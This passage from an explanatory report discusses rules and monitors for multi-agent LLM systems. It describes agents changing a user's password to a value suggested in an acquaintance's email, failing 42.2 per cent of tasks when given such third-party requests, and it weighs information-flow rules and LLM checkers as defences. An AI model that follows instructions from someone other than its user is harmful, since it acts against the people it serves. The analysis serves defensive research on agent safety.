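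The rule is a safety property, so it doesn't ensure that the order ever goes out. If the agents kept writing to each other, the server could block the order indefinitely. An engineer would have to add a deadline and decide what happens to messages that are still unread when it passes.

### Do such rules miss what matters?

Critics can object that these rules cover actions but not what the actions mean. The server can ensure that an agent has read Ana's message, but not that the order complies with it. With the rule in force, more than a quarter of the Opus 5 reruns and more than a third of the Sonnet 5 reruns still failed.

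The tests by Lia and Roy Dipta on simulated apps strengthen the objection. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen, but an email from an acquaintance suggests a different password. An agent that follows the email makes a permitted change in a permitted app, but with the wrong value. Such requests from someone other than the user made the agents fail 42.2 per cent of the tasks. A permission would help if the message asked for a change in an app outside the task.

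Defenders of such rules can reply that checking where a value came from is often enough. An information-flow rule could require the new password to come from the user's own request, and software can check this without judging Michael's advice. The rule is harder to apply when an agent rewrites what it reads. Once Michael's email is in the context, it may influence every sentence the agent writes afterward, and software outside the agent can't determine which sentences it influenced. A strict rule would have to treat all of them as coming from Michael, which might block most of the agent's useful work.

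Engineers can also turn part of the meaning into an action that software can check. With the acknowledgements in the last row of the table, for example, a server can check whether an owner has confirmed an order even if it can't judge the order itself. Acknowledgements seem to help, but the uncertainty ranges overlap with those for the simpler rule. Where meaning can't be turned into an action, a second language model can judge the agent's action in context, as the better checker in LatentRiskBench did. Engineers can then only measure how reliable that model is, as with the camera network, and can no longer claim a proof.

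A rule in a shared server applies to every agent that uses the server, and it stays in force when a provider replaces a model. But it covers only that server. In the chatbot example, the database, the crisis detector and the language model could each enforce their own rules, and the needless report could still result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that detecting and limiting such compounding failures will take measures that no single party can put in place.
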